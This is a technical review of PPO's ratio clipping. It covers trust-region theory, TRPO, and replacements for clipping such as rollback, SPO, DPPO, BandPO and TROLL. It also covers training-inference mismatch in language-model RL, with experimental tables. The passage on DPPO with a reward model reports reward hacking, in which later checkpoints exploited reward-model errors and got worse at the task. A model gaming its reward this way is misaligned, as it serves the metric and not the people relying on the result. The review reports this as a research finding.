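Ahmadian and colleagues also removed the ratio, which left a plain policy gradient. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat the human-written reference summaries 70.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% for PPO. For Llama on dialogue, the figures were 52.3% and 32.0%. The plain version also estimated advantages differently, which the team found clearly affected the reward, so these gaps don't measure the effect of clipping alone. Even without clipping, a KL penalty in these runs discouraged the policy from moving far from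 the reference policy.

On simulated robots, ratios leave the interval much more often. Wang and colleagues found that more than 30% were outside it at the end of an iteration on Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5% for language models, because it counts ratios beyond either end of the interval, regardless of the advantage, and is measured when the policy has moved furthest. But experiments that removed clipping also support a difference, since the robots failed without it and the language models trained on preferences did not.

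Clipping can matter for language models as well as robots. The small language model that Yao and colleagues trained on stale data collapsed without it. Ahmadian and colleagues describe their own training as close to "on-policy", meaning that the current policy stayed close to the one that generated the data, so clipping had little effect.

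## Whether clipping creates a trust region

Clipping stops a sample from pushing its own ratio further. Premise 3 is the much stronger claim that clipping every sample keeps the whole policy in a region where estimates from the old policy's data remain reliable. To test it, we need to know why these estimates are more reliable when the new policy is close to the old one, and how close the two stay in PPO.

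### Why closeness matters

Suppose the walking robot takes two steps in a row, and the old policy almost always takes short ones. Replacing either short step with a long one gains 1, but taking two long steps makes the robot stumble and lose 8. The old policy almost never takes two long steps, so in its data each long step has an advantage of +1. If a new policy takes each step long with probability p, adding these advantages gives a predicted gain of 2p. But the robot takes exactly one long step with probability 2p(1 − p) and stumbles with probability p², so the true gain is 2p(1 − p) − 8p² = 2p − 10p².

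| Probability of a long step | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The total variation (TV) between the two policies is about p at each step. The prediction is nearly right for a small change but has the wrong sign for a large one.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, proves that this pattern is general. The proof uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

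Their starting point is an exact formula for the difference in performance between two policies:

true improvement = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A, over situations and actions from the new policy

Here A is the advantage under the old policy. The batch comes from the old policy, so TRPO replaces this formula with a surrogate that keeps the old policy's situations and corrects only the mix of actions:

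surrogate gain L = 1/(1 − γ) × average of r·A, over the old policy's data

Apart from the constant factor, this is PPO's objective without clipping. At the old policy, the surrogate gain and the true improvement are both zero and have the same gradient, so they agree to first order. They differ only because the surrogate accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one but not for later departures, as with the robot's second long step. If the chance of a departure is at most α at each step, the chance of two is of order α². This gives the improvement bound:

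true improvement ≥ L − 4ξγ/(1 − γ)² × α²

Here ξ is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest TV between the two policies in any situation. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is certain to be better than the old one. Qi and colleagues use 2 instead of 4 in the bound, which halves the penalty but doesn't change the conclusions below.

### How TRPO enforces closeness

An algorithm could maximise the right-hand side of the bound directly. But with γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, the penalty's coefficient is 39,600, and Schulman and colleagues found that the theoretical coefficient would make the steps very small. TRPO uses a constraint instead:

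maximise L, subject to average KL divergence from the old policy ≤ δ

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" limited the KL divergence to δ = 0.01 for its simulated robots. In each iteration, TRPO works out a direction and a step size from approximations of the surrogate and the KL divergence. It then measures the actual KL divergence on the batch and shortens the step if necessary, replacing the old policy only when the divergence is within the limit and the surrogate has improved.

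TRPO's constraint is weaker than the theory requires, because it limits the average KL divergence over the sampled situations, not the largest divergence in any situation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* could test the stricter version only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. The constraint did help on harder tasks. TRPO learned to make simulated robots hop and walk, while a version with a fixed penalty on the KL divergence produced no gait that moved them forward.

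### The case for clipping

The best argument for clipping is that TV is half the average of |r − 1|, so if every action's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 in every situation, TV could not exceed 0.1. The KL divergence from the old policy would be at most about 0.02, the value when half the probability mass has a ratio of 0.8 and half has a ratio of 1.2.

These limits are close to TRPO's. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a TV of up to 0.07. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a limit on TV leaves more room for improvement than the corresponding limit on KL divergence, because it allows every policy that the KL limit allows and more. If clipping kept all ratios in the interval, it would give PPO a real trust region without TRPO's heavy computation.

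Clipping can also be defended without a trust region. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but it satisfies the conditions of mirror learning, a theory that guarantees improvement at every iteration. The theory assumes exact advantages and an exact maximum of the objective in every situation. Under those assumptions, it hardly matters whether the new policy stays close to the old one, because a policy that switches to the action with the highest advantage in every situation also never gets worse. The guarantee therefore cannot show that clipping keeps the policy close enough when the advantages are estimates.

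With real data, PPO does not guarantee that an update improves the policy. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, point out that the clipped objective is not a lower bound on the true improvement. It limits how much any one sample can add to the predicted gain, but it includes no penalty for unfamiliar states that the new policy may reach.

### Why ratios leave the interval

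A sample outside the interval no longer pushes its own ratio outward, but other samples can still push it further. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of a good action in two similar situations and has twice as much effect in the first. The action starts at a probability of 0.5 in both. As the parameter rises, the ratio in the first situation reaches 1.2 and that sample stops contributing. The sample from the second situation keeps raising the parameter until its own ratio reaches 1.2, by which point the ratio in the first is about 1.38.

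Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a ratio is already outside the interval and the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that moves it further out, a small enough gradient step will move it further out. They checked about a million samples from their benchmark tasks and found this condition in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Momentum in the optimiser can also push a ratio further out.

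More thorough optimisation would not solve the problem, because even the policy that maximises the clipped objective exactly can lie outside the interval, as Liu (2026) finds in *The Clipping Function in PPO*. For example, suppose the old policy takes a common action with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, and their advantages are −1 and +9. The objective keeps rising until the common action's ratio has fallen to 0.8, which is a probability of 0.72. The rare action then has probability 0.28, a ratio of 2.8, and TV is 0.18, well above the supposed limit of 0.1. Beyond this point the objective is flat, so a policy that never takes the common action scores equally well.

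Liu's formula applies when clipping is combined with a KL penalty towards the old policy. With the penalty, only one policy in the flat part of the objective is optimal, but the effective clipping interval still depends on the situation and the action. The interval widens when ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 cannot make the probabilities sum to 1, which Liu calls "leaky" clipping. As a result, adding the same constant to every advantage can change the best policy, which does not happen with an ordinary policy gradient.

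Random errors in the advantages can help keep ratios inside the clipping range, here 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the same action in the same situation gets an advantage of +4 in some samples and −4 in others. Above a ratio of 1.2, the positive samples have no gradient, but the negative ones still do, and they push the ratio back down. Liu shows that when an action has advantages of both signs, the ratio that maximizes the clipped objective always lies within the range, if we ignore the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. But a robot or a language model rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice in a batch, so this correction depends on updates for one situation also changing the network's output in similar ones.

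### How far PPO's policies move

Wang and colleagues tested PPO on six robot tasks with ε = 0.2, training for one million time steps, or 20 million on Humanoid. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios ended an iteration outside the clipping interval, and the largest ratio exceeded 4 on all six. The largest KL divergence in any sampled situation also grew during training.

Clipping still had a strong effect. The largest ratios and KL divergences were much greater with ε = 0.6 or no clipping, and with ε = 0.6 the KL divergence reached 40 in some situations.

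A few ratios can be large without the policy as a whole moving far, so the average of |r − 1| is a better measure of the overall change. Xie and colleagues recorded the highest batch average in each training run, again on six robot tasks. With a three-layer policy network, this maximum was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four of the tasks. Halving these values gives a TV of roughly 0.08 to 0.11, which is close to the limit that clipping is supposed to enforce.

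On the other two tasks, the average exceeded 2,500. With seven layers and the same settings, the average reached between 113 and about 4,000 on all six tasks, and PPO's scores fell on every one. TV cannot exceed 1, so the true average of |r − 1| cannot exceed 2, and these values therefore do not measure TV. They show that training had made some sampled actions thousands of times more probable.

How far the ratios move also depends on the amount of optimisation. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* reports tests on Ant with a gradually falling learning rate. Even at ε = 0.1, the setting with the best score, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. More passes over each batch spread the ratios further, with the same clip range and learning rate schedule.

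### What one sampled action reveals

Even when a sampled action's ratio stays inside the interval, the policy can change a lot, because the ratio describes only that action. Suppose that in one situation the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the batch contains only the first action. Updates for other situations then change these probabilities to 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The sampled action's ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. But TV is 0.8, and the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite because the third action has become impossible.

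The example needs at least three actions, because with two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, limiting the sampled action's ratio does not limit the KL divergence. They prove the same for robots that draw continuous actions from a bell curve. The curve can become extremely narrow and its centre can shift so that the sampled action keeps the same probability density while almost every other action becomes far less likely.

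Xie and colleagues object that the example above is an extreme case with a single data point, whereas real batches are large. Its old policy would have chosen the third action 80% of the time, so many samples from the same situation would have revealed the change. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* adds that the improvement bound depends on TV, not KL divergence, and that limiting every action's ratio limits TV.

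Both replies are correct, but PPO rarely gets many samples from the same situation. Qi and colleagues describe the sampled ratio as a single-sample estimate of TV, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that this makes the effective trust region sensitive to sampling noise. Over a batch the errors can average out, as in the tasks where Xie and colleagues found a TV of about 0.1. But PPO clips each sample based on its own ratio, not the batch average. In language models, this leads to systematic errors for rare and common tokens.

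### What the bound can certify

Suppose clipping worked perfectly and every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 in every situation. TV would then be at most 0.1. Take γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1. In any situation, the new policy's average advantage is at most twice the TV, or 0.2, so the surrogate gain is at most 0.2 × 100 = 20. The penalty in the bound at a TV of 0.1 is

4 × 0.99 / 0.01² × 0.1² = 396

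or 198 with the constant that Qi and colleagues use. Even in the best case, the bound guarantees only that performance will not fall by more than 376. To certify any improvement at all, the largest TV would have to be below about 0.005, which corresponds to a clip range of about 0.01.

TRPO's practical constraint does no better by this standard. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that limiting the average KL divergence also bounds how much performance can fall. With δ = 0.01 and the same γ and advantages, that bound is about 1,400, but the exact formula for the difference in performance between two policies shows that performance cannot fall by more than 100.

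For language models, Qi and colleagues derive a bound without discounting, in which the answer's length, T, replaces 1/(1 − γ). The penalty is 2ξT(T − 1) times the squared maximum TV, where ξ is now the largest absolute reward. With 500 tokens, rewards of at most 1 and a TV of 0.1 at every token, the penalty is 4,990 and the surrogate gain is at most 100. A second version uses the average TV and gives a penalty of 200 in the same example. This penalty is always at least twice the largest possible surrogate gain, so the second version can't guarantee an improvement, though it does limit how large a loss can be.

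These are worst-case bounds, and TRPO and PPO usually improve far more than the bounds guarantee. The theory explains why a policy should stay close to the old one, but only experiments can show whether a clip range of 0.2 keeps it close enough.

### Clipping or implementation details

Experiments on clipping are hard to interpret because standard PPO software contains many other changes. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine, including reward scaling, a special initialization of the network's parameters, and a learning rate that falls during training. The researchers removed these details from PPO and added versions of them to TRPO. They also trained PPO without clipping, using the combination of details that worked best. Each average covers at least 80 trained policies.

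| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. When PPO ran without the implementation details, the differences were −56, 99 and 88 points. Most of PPO's advantage therefore came from those details, and TRPO with the details did better than standard PPO on Humanoid.

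The details also affected how far the policy moved. On Humanoid, PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded 1.2, with or without the details. The average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed below 0.07, the limit the team had set for TRPO. This divergence tended to rise throughout training without the details, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell, although the clipping rule was the same. The falling learning rate is a likely reason, but the team did not test this separately.

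Engstrom and colleagues also argue that whether the policy stays close to the previous one depends more on the optimiser than on clipping, since clipping does not limit the size of the first step in each iteration.

In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, PPO without clipping did about as well as PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose robots failed on every task without clipping or with ε = 0.6. The learning rates may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues kept the usual 0.0003, while Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version, which gave policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. Smaller steps can therefore replace much of what clipping does on these tasks, and clipping makes larger steps usable.

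### Pulling the policy back

If closeness matters and clipping does not guarantee it, a stronger mechanism might help. Wang and colleagues tested three changes to PPO:

- **Rollback.** Outside the interval, the objective slopes back towards the edge instead of staying flat. With the team's usual setting, the reversed slope is 0.3 times as steep as the original one. The lucky sample with a ratio of 1.287 would then have a gradient that pulls it back towards 1.2.
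- **KL trigger.** The sample loses its gradient when the KL divergence in its situation passes a limit, whatever its own ratio is. This covers all the actions, including those missing from the batch.
- **Truly PPO.** When the KL divergence passes the limit and the sample's objective has improved, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the divergence, which pulls the whole distribution back.

With rollback, far fewer ratios ended outside the interval. The two methods that use KL divergence had lower maximum KL divergences than PPO. The table shows how many thousands of time steps each method needed to reach a fixed score.

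| Task | PPO | Rollback | KL trigger | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 240 | 198 | 166 |
| Walker2d | 454 | 337 | 362 | 244 |
| Swimmer | 564 | 374 | 276 | 411 |
| HalfCheetah | 148 | 152 | 128 | 133 |
| Reacher | 178 | 203 | 157 | 183 |
| Humanoid | 7,241 | 5,059 | 5,373 | 5,920 |

Truly PPO needed 62% as many steps as PPO on Hopper and 54% as many on Walker2d, and its average rewards late in training were 15% and 25% higher. On the easier Reacher task, the two methods differed little. The results support the idea that keeping the new policy close to the old one helps, but the method that kept them closest did not always perform best. Truly PPO allowed slightly larger KL divergences on some tasks than the KL trigger alone, yet it scored higher on five of the six tasks. TRPO, which enforces its limit explicitly, reached the target score faster than PPO on five tasks but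 never reached it on HalfCheetah.

Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

r·A − |A|/(2ε) × (r − 1)²

For a good action, this expression is highest at r = 1 + ε, and for a bad one at r = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, it has the same target as clipping, but the gradient from every sample beyond the target moves its ratio back toward it. In the seven-layer networks where PPO's average |r − 1| reached the hundreds or thousands, SPO kept it below 0.2 and scored higher on all six tasks. With three layers, PPO scored higher on three of the six tasks, all of them tasks where its ratios had stayed under control. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) applies the same idea to language models but measures distance by the divergence between the distributions instead of the ratio.

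*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* replaces clipping with early stopping. It uses the unclipped objective and stops training on a batch when the batch average of |r − 1| passes 0.25, which corresponds to a TV of about 0.125. In five runs per task, this method clearly beat clipped PPO on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d. Adding a similar stopping rule based on KL divergence to ordinary PPO also improved its scores on several tasks and limited how far its ratios moved from 1. OpenAI's teaching implementation of PPO already includes such a rule, so some of the stability that users attribute to clipping may come from early stopping.

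Lascu and colleagues derived a bound that uses the average squared total variation distance instead of its maximum, and used it to build an objective that guarantees improvement if maximised exactly. Despite this better theoretical guarantee, their method performed about as well as PPO in experiments.

### An incentive and a constraint

TRPO enforces a constraint. It measures the distance to the old policy and shortens any step that goes too far, so its limit holds on the batch whatever the learning rate. PPO's clipping only removes the incentive to push a sample's ratio further, so other samples, momentum or one large step can still move the policy.

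Rollback and SPO are also incentives, but stronger ones than clipping, because they penalize further movement away from the old policy. Early stopping is closer to a constraint because it stops all updates once the measured distance is too large. But it does not undo the last update, which may already have exceeded the limit.

Premise 3 is therefore true only as a tendency. On simulated robots with small networks and well-chosen settings, clipping often keeps the average TV near 0.1. With a deeper network or more passes over the data, the policy can move much further under the same clip range. Engineers cannot tell how far the policy has moved just by knowing that ε = 0.2, so they have to measure the average KL divergence or the average of |r − 1| during training.

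## Probability ratios in language models

Alibaba's Qwen3 language models pick each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, but *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) found that five to ten tokens usually hold 99.999% of the probability. For the other tokens, which are very unlikely, the ratio is a poor guide to how much probability has moved. A second problem with the ratio is that the program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

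### Rare and common tokens

The probability mass that a token gains or loses is its old probability times r − 1. Clipping limits r − 1 regardless of the old probability. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a rare token that becomes more probable and a common one that becomes less probable. The last column assumes that the rare token has a positive advantage and the common token a negative one.

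| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Mass moved | Clipping with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | no gradient |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | full gradient |

The common token moves 19 times as much probability mass, but only the rare token loses its gradient. If the rare token's ratio ended every iteration at 1.2, the token would need more than 25 iterations to go from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. The upper limit has no effect on tokens with a probability above about 0.83, because a ratio of 1.2 would require a new probability greater than 1.

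*Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using only good tokens. At a ratio of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.8 gains 0.16, while a token at 0.01 gains 0.002. Clipping therefore makes it easier to reinforce tokens the model already prefers than unusual ones that worked.

The ratio of a single sampled token is also a very noisy estimate of total variation (TV). Its variance grows without limit as probability moves onto tokens that were very unlikely under the old policy. Such tokens are common as a group, even though each one is rare. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a probability of 0.01 or less, which would be about 39 tokens in a 500-token answer.

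Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often while training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The lists included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", so they concluded that clipping interferes with tokens that matter for reasoning. This is weak evidence, because a count of clipped tokens will favour tokens that are common in mathematical text, and the lists also contain "the", "in" and the comma.

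### Limiting probability mass instead

Qi and colleagues propose a replacement called Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). Like PPO, it blocks a sample's gradient only if the gradient would push the ratio further from 1. But to determine whether the policy has moved too far, it uses an estimate of the TV or KL divergence between the two distributions instead of the ratio.

Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO, called "binary", treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else. Binary TV is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is 0.01 for the rare token above and 0.19 for the common one.

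This estimate still uses only one token, so it misses probability that moves between the others. A second version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens, which would reveal most of these shifts. The two versions performed about equally well in Qi and colleagues' tests.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, keep clipping but let the clip range depend on the token's old probability p. They set a limit δ on the divergence and work out the highest and lowest ratios that the token could have within it. For TV, these are

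1 + δ/p and 1 − δ/p

With δ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.01 may thus reach a ratio of 11, while a token at 0.5 may reach only 1.2. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* shows that binary TV in DPPO gives the same gradients as clipping with these limits. KL divergence has no such formula, so BandPO finds the limits numerically. The calculation assumes that all the other tokens grow or shrink by the same factor, as does the binary version of KL divergence. The two teams therefore arrived at essentially the same rule from different ideas. Cai and colleagues use a related limit of 1 ± √(δ/p), based on an approximation of KL divergence.

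The rules differ considerably in how far they let a token's probability move. This table shows the probability at which the gradient becomes zero for a good token that starts at 0.0001 and a bad token that starts at 0.99.

| Rule | Good token starting at 0.0001 | Bad token starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.00012 | 0.79 |
| TV limit, δ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| KL limit, δ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
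| Cai and colleagues, δ = 0.02 | 0.0015 | 0.85 |

Qi and colleagues used the TV limit of 0.2 in most of their large experiments. This setting allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that they warn about. It restricts very common tokens almost exactly as clipping does, but lets the probabilities of rarer tokens change far more. The KL limit also lets rare tokens change more than clipping does, and it restricts common tokens more tightly.

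### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Language-model training normally uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they use different low-level code and add numbers in different orders. Computers round after every operation, so the order affects the result. The resulting difference in token probabilities is called the training-inference mismatch.

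*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch between the generating program and the training program through one sentence by an 8-billion-parameter model, which began "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs agreed closely at most positions, but after "states" the generating program ranked "that" first, while the training program ranked a colon and a new line first. In another model's training batches, the average disagreement was small, but the largest was close to 1 in log probability, a factor of about 2.7. A token with that much disagreement has a ratio far outside the clipping interval from 0.8 to 1.2 even before training changes the model.

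Rare tokens suffer most here too. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the ratio between the two programs' probabilities as

p + (1 − p) · eᵈ

where p is the training program's probability for the token and d is the difference in log-odds. They measured d across tokens of all kinds and found that its spread hardly depends on p. Suppose eᵈ is 1.5. A token with p = 0.99 then has a ratio of 1.005, and a token with p = 0.01 has a ratio of about 1.5.

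The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called "experts". A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, and the error then spreads through the later layers.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found that the mismatch alone can ruin a training run, even when no batch is reused. The experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with REINFORCE and used each batch for one gradient step, so there was no stale data from reuse. It compared ordinary generating software with VeXact, a generating program that reproduces the training program's probabilities bit for bit. With the ordinary software, the training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.753. The final score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for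 high-school students, was 0.067 with the ordinary software and 0.534 with VeXact.

One remedy multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities. This corrects the error on average, but a few tokens can get very large weights, so engineers often cap the weight at a fixed value. Qi and colleagues found that this cap made training collapse earlier, probably because it mostly shrinks the gradients of rare tokens. Yu and colleagues tighten the cap as the model becomes more confident in a token, which spreads the error more evenly. Their method had the best average score across five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. Other teams reduce the mismatch itself, by using a more precise number format or by recording which experts the generating program chose and making the training program reuse them.

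### Which policy to stay close to

Because of the mismatch, the old policy has two sets of probabilities. The generating program can record each token's probability as it writes, or the training program can recompute it afterwards. Either set can define the anchor, the policy from which the limit is measured.

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, argue that the anchor does not have to be the policy that generated the data. In their view, PPO uses the old policy for two separate jobs. The first is to correct for the data having come from another policy, and this requires the probabilities of the policy that produced it. The second is to control how fast the policy changes, for which any recent policy will do. Their "decoupled" objective uses a different policy for each job:

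(π_recent / π_data) × min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), with r = π / π_recent

Here π is the action's probability under the current policy, π_data is its probability under the policy that generated the data, and π_recent is its probability under a more recent policy.

This was tested on 16 video games by holding each batch back for a number of iterations before PPO used it. When a single policy did both jobs, even a short delay hurt performance. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old. But for very stale data, anchoring the limit to the policy that generated the data made training more stable.

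*QaRL* (2026) describes how to apply the decoupled objective to training-inference mismatch, with the recomputed probabilities as π_recent and the recorded ones as π_data. Qi and colleagues call this common practice in open-source software, but argue against it because the improvement bound depends on the distance to the policy that generated the data, whose probabilities are the recorded ones. When they switched a stable version of DPPO to the decoupled objective and changed nothing else, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed.

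The two results can both be right. Hilton and colleagues studied a fixed delay, such as a policy that stays eight iterations behind, but the mismatch between the two programs can grow during training. If the limit uses recomputed probabilities, every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step, however much the programs disagree, so the limit cannot react to that growth. Qi and colleagues estimate that using recorded probabilities also cuts the cost of training by about 25%, because it skips the recomputation.

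An outside test in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also found that recomputed probabilities were a worse anchor than recorded ones, but the reward fell with both. The test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with ordinary clipping. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered, and eventually dropped almost to zero. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The paper's proposed explanation is that the training program computes the gradient, so a step that makes a good token more probable in that program may not make it more probable in the generating program. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction.

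### Which updates cause collapse

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset. They chose problems that the starting model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy and failure would be easy to recognise. Each iteration used 64 problems with eight answers per problem and took four gradient steps.

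| Method | Limit | Anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with ratio | none | none | collapsed |
| The same with the ratio capped at 3 (CISPO) | none | none | collapsed |
| MiniRL | ratio from 0.8 to 1.28 | recomputed | collapsed |
| MiniRL with the ratio capped at 3 | ratio from 0.8 to 1.28 | recomputed | collapsed |
| GRPO | ratio from 0.8 to 1.28 | recorded | no collapse reported |
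| DPPO | TV of 0.15 or KL of 0.05 | recorded | stable, near-perfect reward |

MiniRL is a variant of PPO by Zheng and colleagues. In both pairs of methods, the capped version collapsed sooner.

The team then looked for the updates that make the plain policy gradient collapse. They blocked only updates on tokens that came from below-average answers and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since the generating program recorded it. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them was enough to stabilise training. Training still collapsed when the team raised the threshold to 0.8, or when they applied the 0.5 threshold to recomputed probabilities.

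This is strong evidence about the cause because the experiment changed so little. The result also fits *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, which traced a collapse to tokens from bad answers that training had made extremely improbable. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a high-probability token can damage the model's knowledge, but they did not test this explanation.

If a probability falls by 0.5 or more, the ratio must be 0.5 or less, well below the lower clipping limit of 0.8. Ordinary clipping with recorded probabilities would therefore have blocked all the harmful updates in the experiment, which may be why GRPO is not among the methods that collapsed. Since the experiment does not show that ratio clipping misses harmful updates, the argument for replacing the ratio has to depend on how well the alternatives learn.

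### Results for limits on probability mass

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO in five larger settings, using models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 mathematics problems. All methods used recorded probabilities. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 in all five. GRPO also collapsed in one setting, where the model already wrote long chains of reasoning. On the mixture-of-experts base model, DPPO beat the other methods even when only they used replayed experts.

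Since DPPO's TV limit of 0.2 hardly changes the treatment of very common tokens, most of its advantage in these runs probably comes from allowing larger ratio changes for rarer ones. A separate experiment by the same team, which relaxed clipping only for rare tokens, supports this explanation.

BandPO's results suggest that tighter limits on common tokens also help. Li and colleagues used BandPO with a KL limit of 0.05 to train four models on mathematics. They compared it with GRPO, GRPO with an upper limit of 1.28, and a "relaxed" BandPO that gave common tokens as much room as the 1.28 limit did. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three competitions.

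| Model | GRPO | GRPO, upper limit 1.28 | Relaxed BandPO | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.4 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 |

BandPO beat ordinary GRPO by 2.4 to 4.4 points and the relaxed version by 0.2 to 1.5 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but almost none of them were good tokens with a probability below 0.2. Under GRPO, such tokens accounted for about 20% of all clipping, and for up to 60% early in training.

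Most of these experiments used automatic checkers, which give nearly noise-free rewards. Qi and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a reward model instead of a checker. DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO in both cases. To see whether the answers themselves had improved, they tested a Qwen3 run on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges answers to open-ended requests. After 150 steps, the win rate adjusted for answer length was 80.9% for DPPO, 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the starting model.

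By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, while GRPO's was 45. But later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval despite their higher rewards. Qi and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The better limit on each update helped the policy increase its reward faster, including the reward it gained from those errors.

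### Projection onto a KL limit

TROLL, the method of Becker and colleagues, corrects the distribution instead of blocking the gradient. Whenever the new distribution for a token is too far from the old one in KL divergence, TROLL replaces it in the objective with the closest distribution that satisfies the limit. The solution is a weighted average of the two distributions' log probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1:

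log π_projected = (η · log π_old + log π_new) / (η + 1) + constant

The number η is zero if the new distribution is already within the limit and grows with the size of the violation. For the common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, if all the other tokens are treated as one alternative, η = 1 gives a projected probability of about 0.95, which is halfway between 0.99 and 0.80 in log-odds.

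The projection depends smoothly on the model's output, so gradients still flow through it. But it applies only inside the objective, and the model can still produce the distribution that broke the limit. TROLL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the model's output towards the projected distribution. To save memory, TROLL stores at most 64 tokens per position.

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 mathematics problems and tested it on held-out problems from the same collection. With GRPO, the success rate was 64.0% with clipping and 69.1% with TROLL. With PPO and a value function, it was 60.2% with clipping and 71.5% with TROLL. The difference was largest for GSPO, a variant that normally clips the ratio of a whole answer. It failed completely with clipping but reached 70.6% with TROLL. Gains were often smaller on a mixture of other mathematics tests, where GRPO improved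 only from 54.1% to 55.1%. TROLL changed roughly as many tokens as clipping did, so the improvement did not come simply from restraining more of them. The experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters and did not include mixture-of-experts models, where the mismatch is greatest.

### Quadratic penalties and the June 2026 critique

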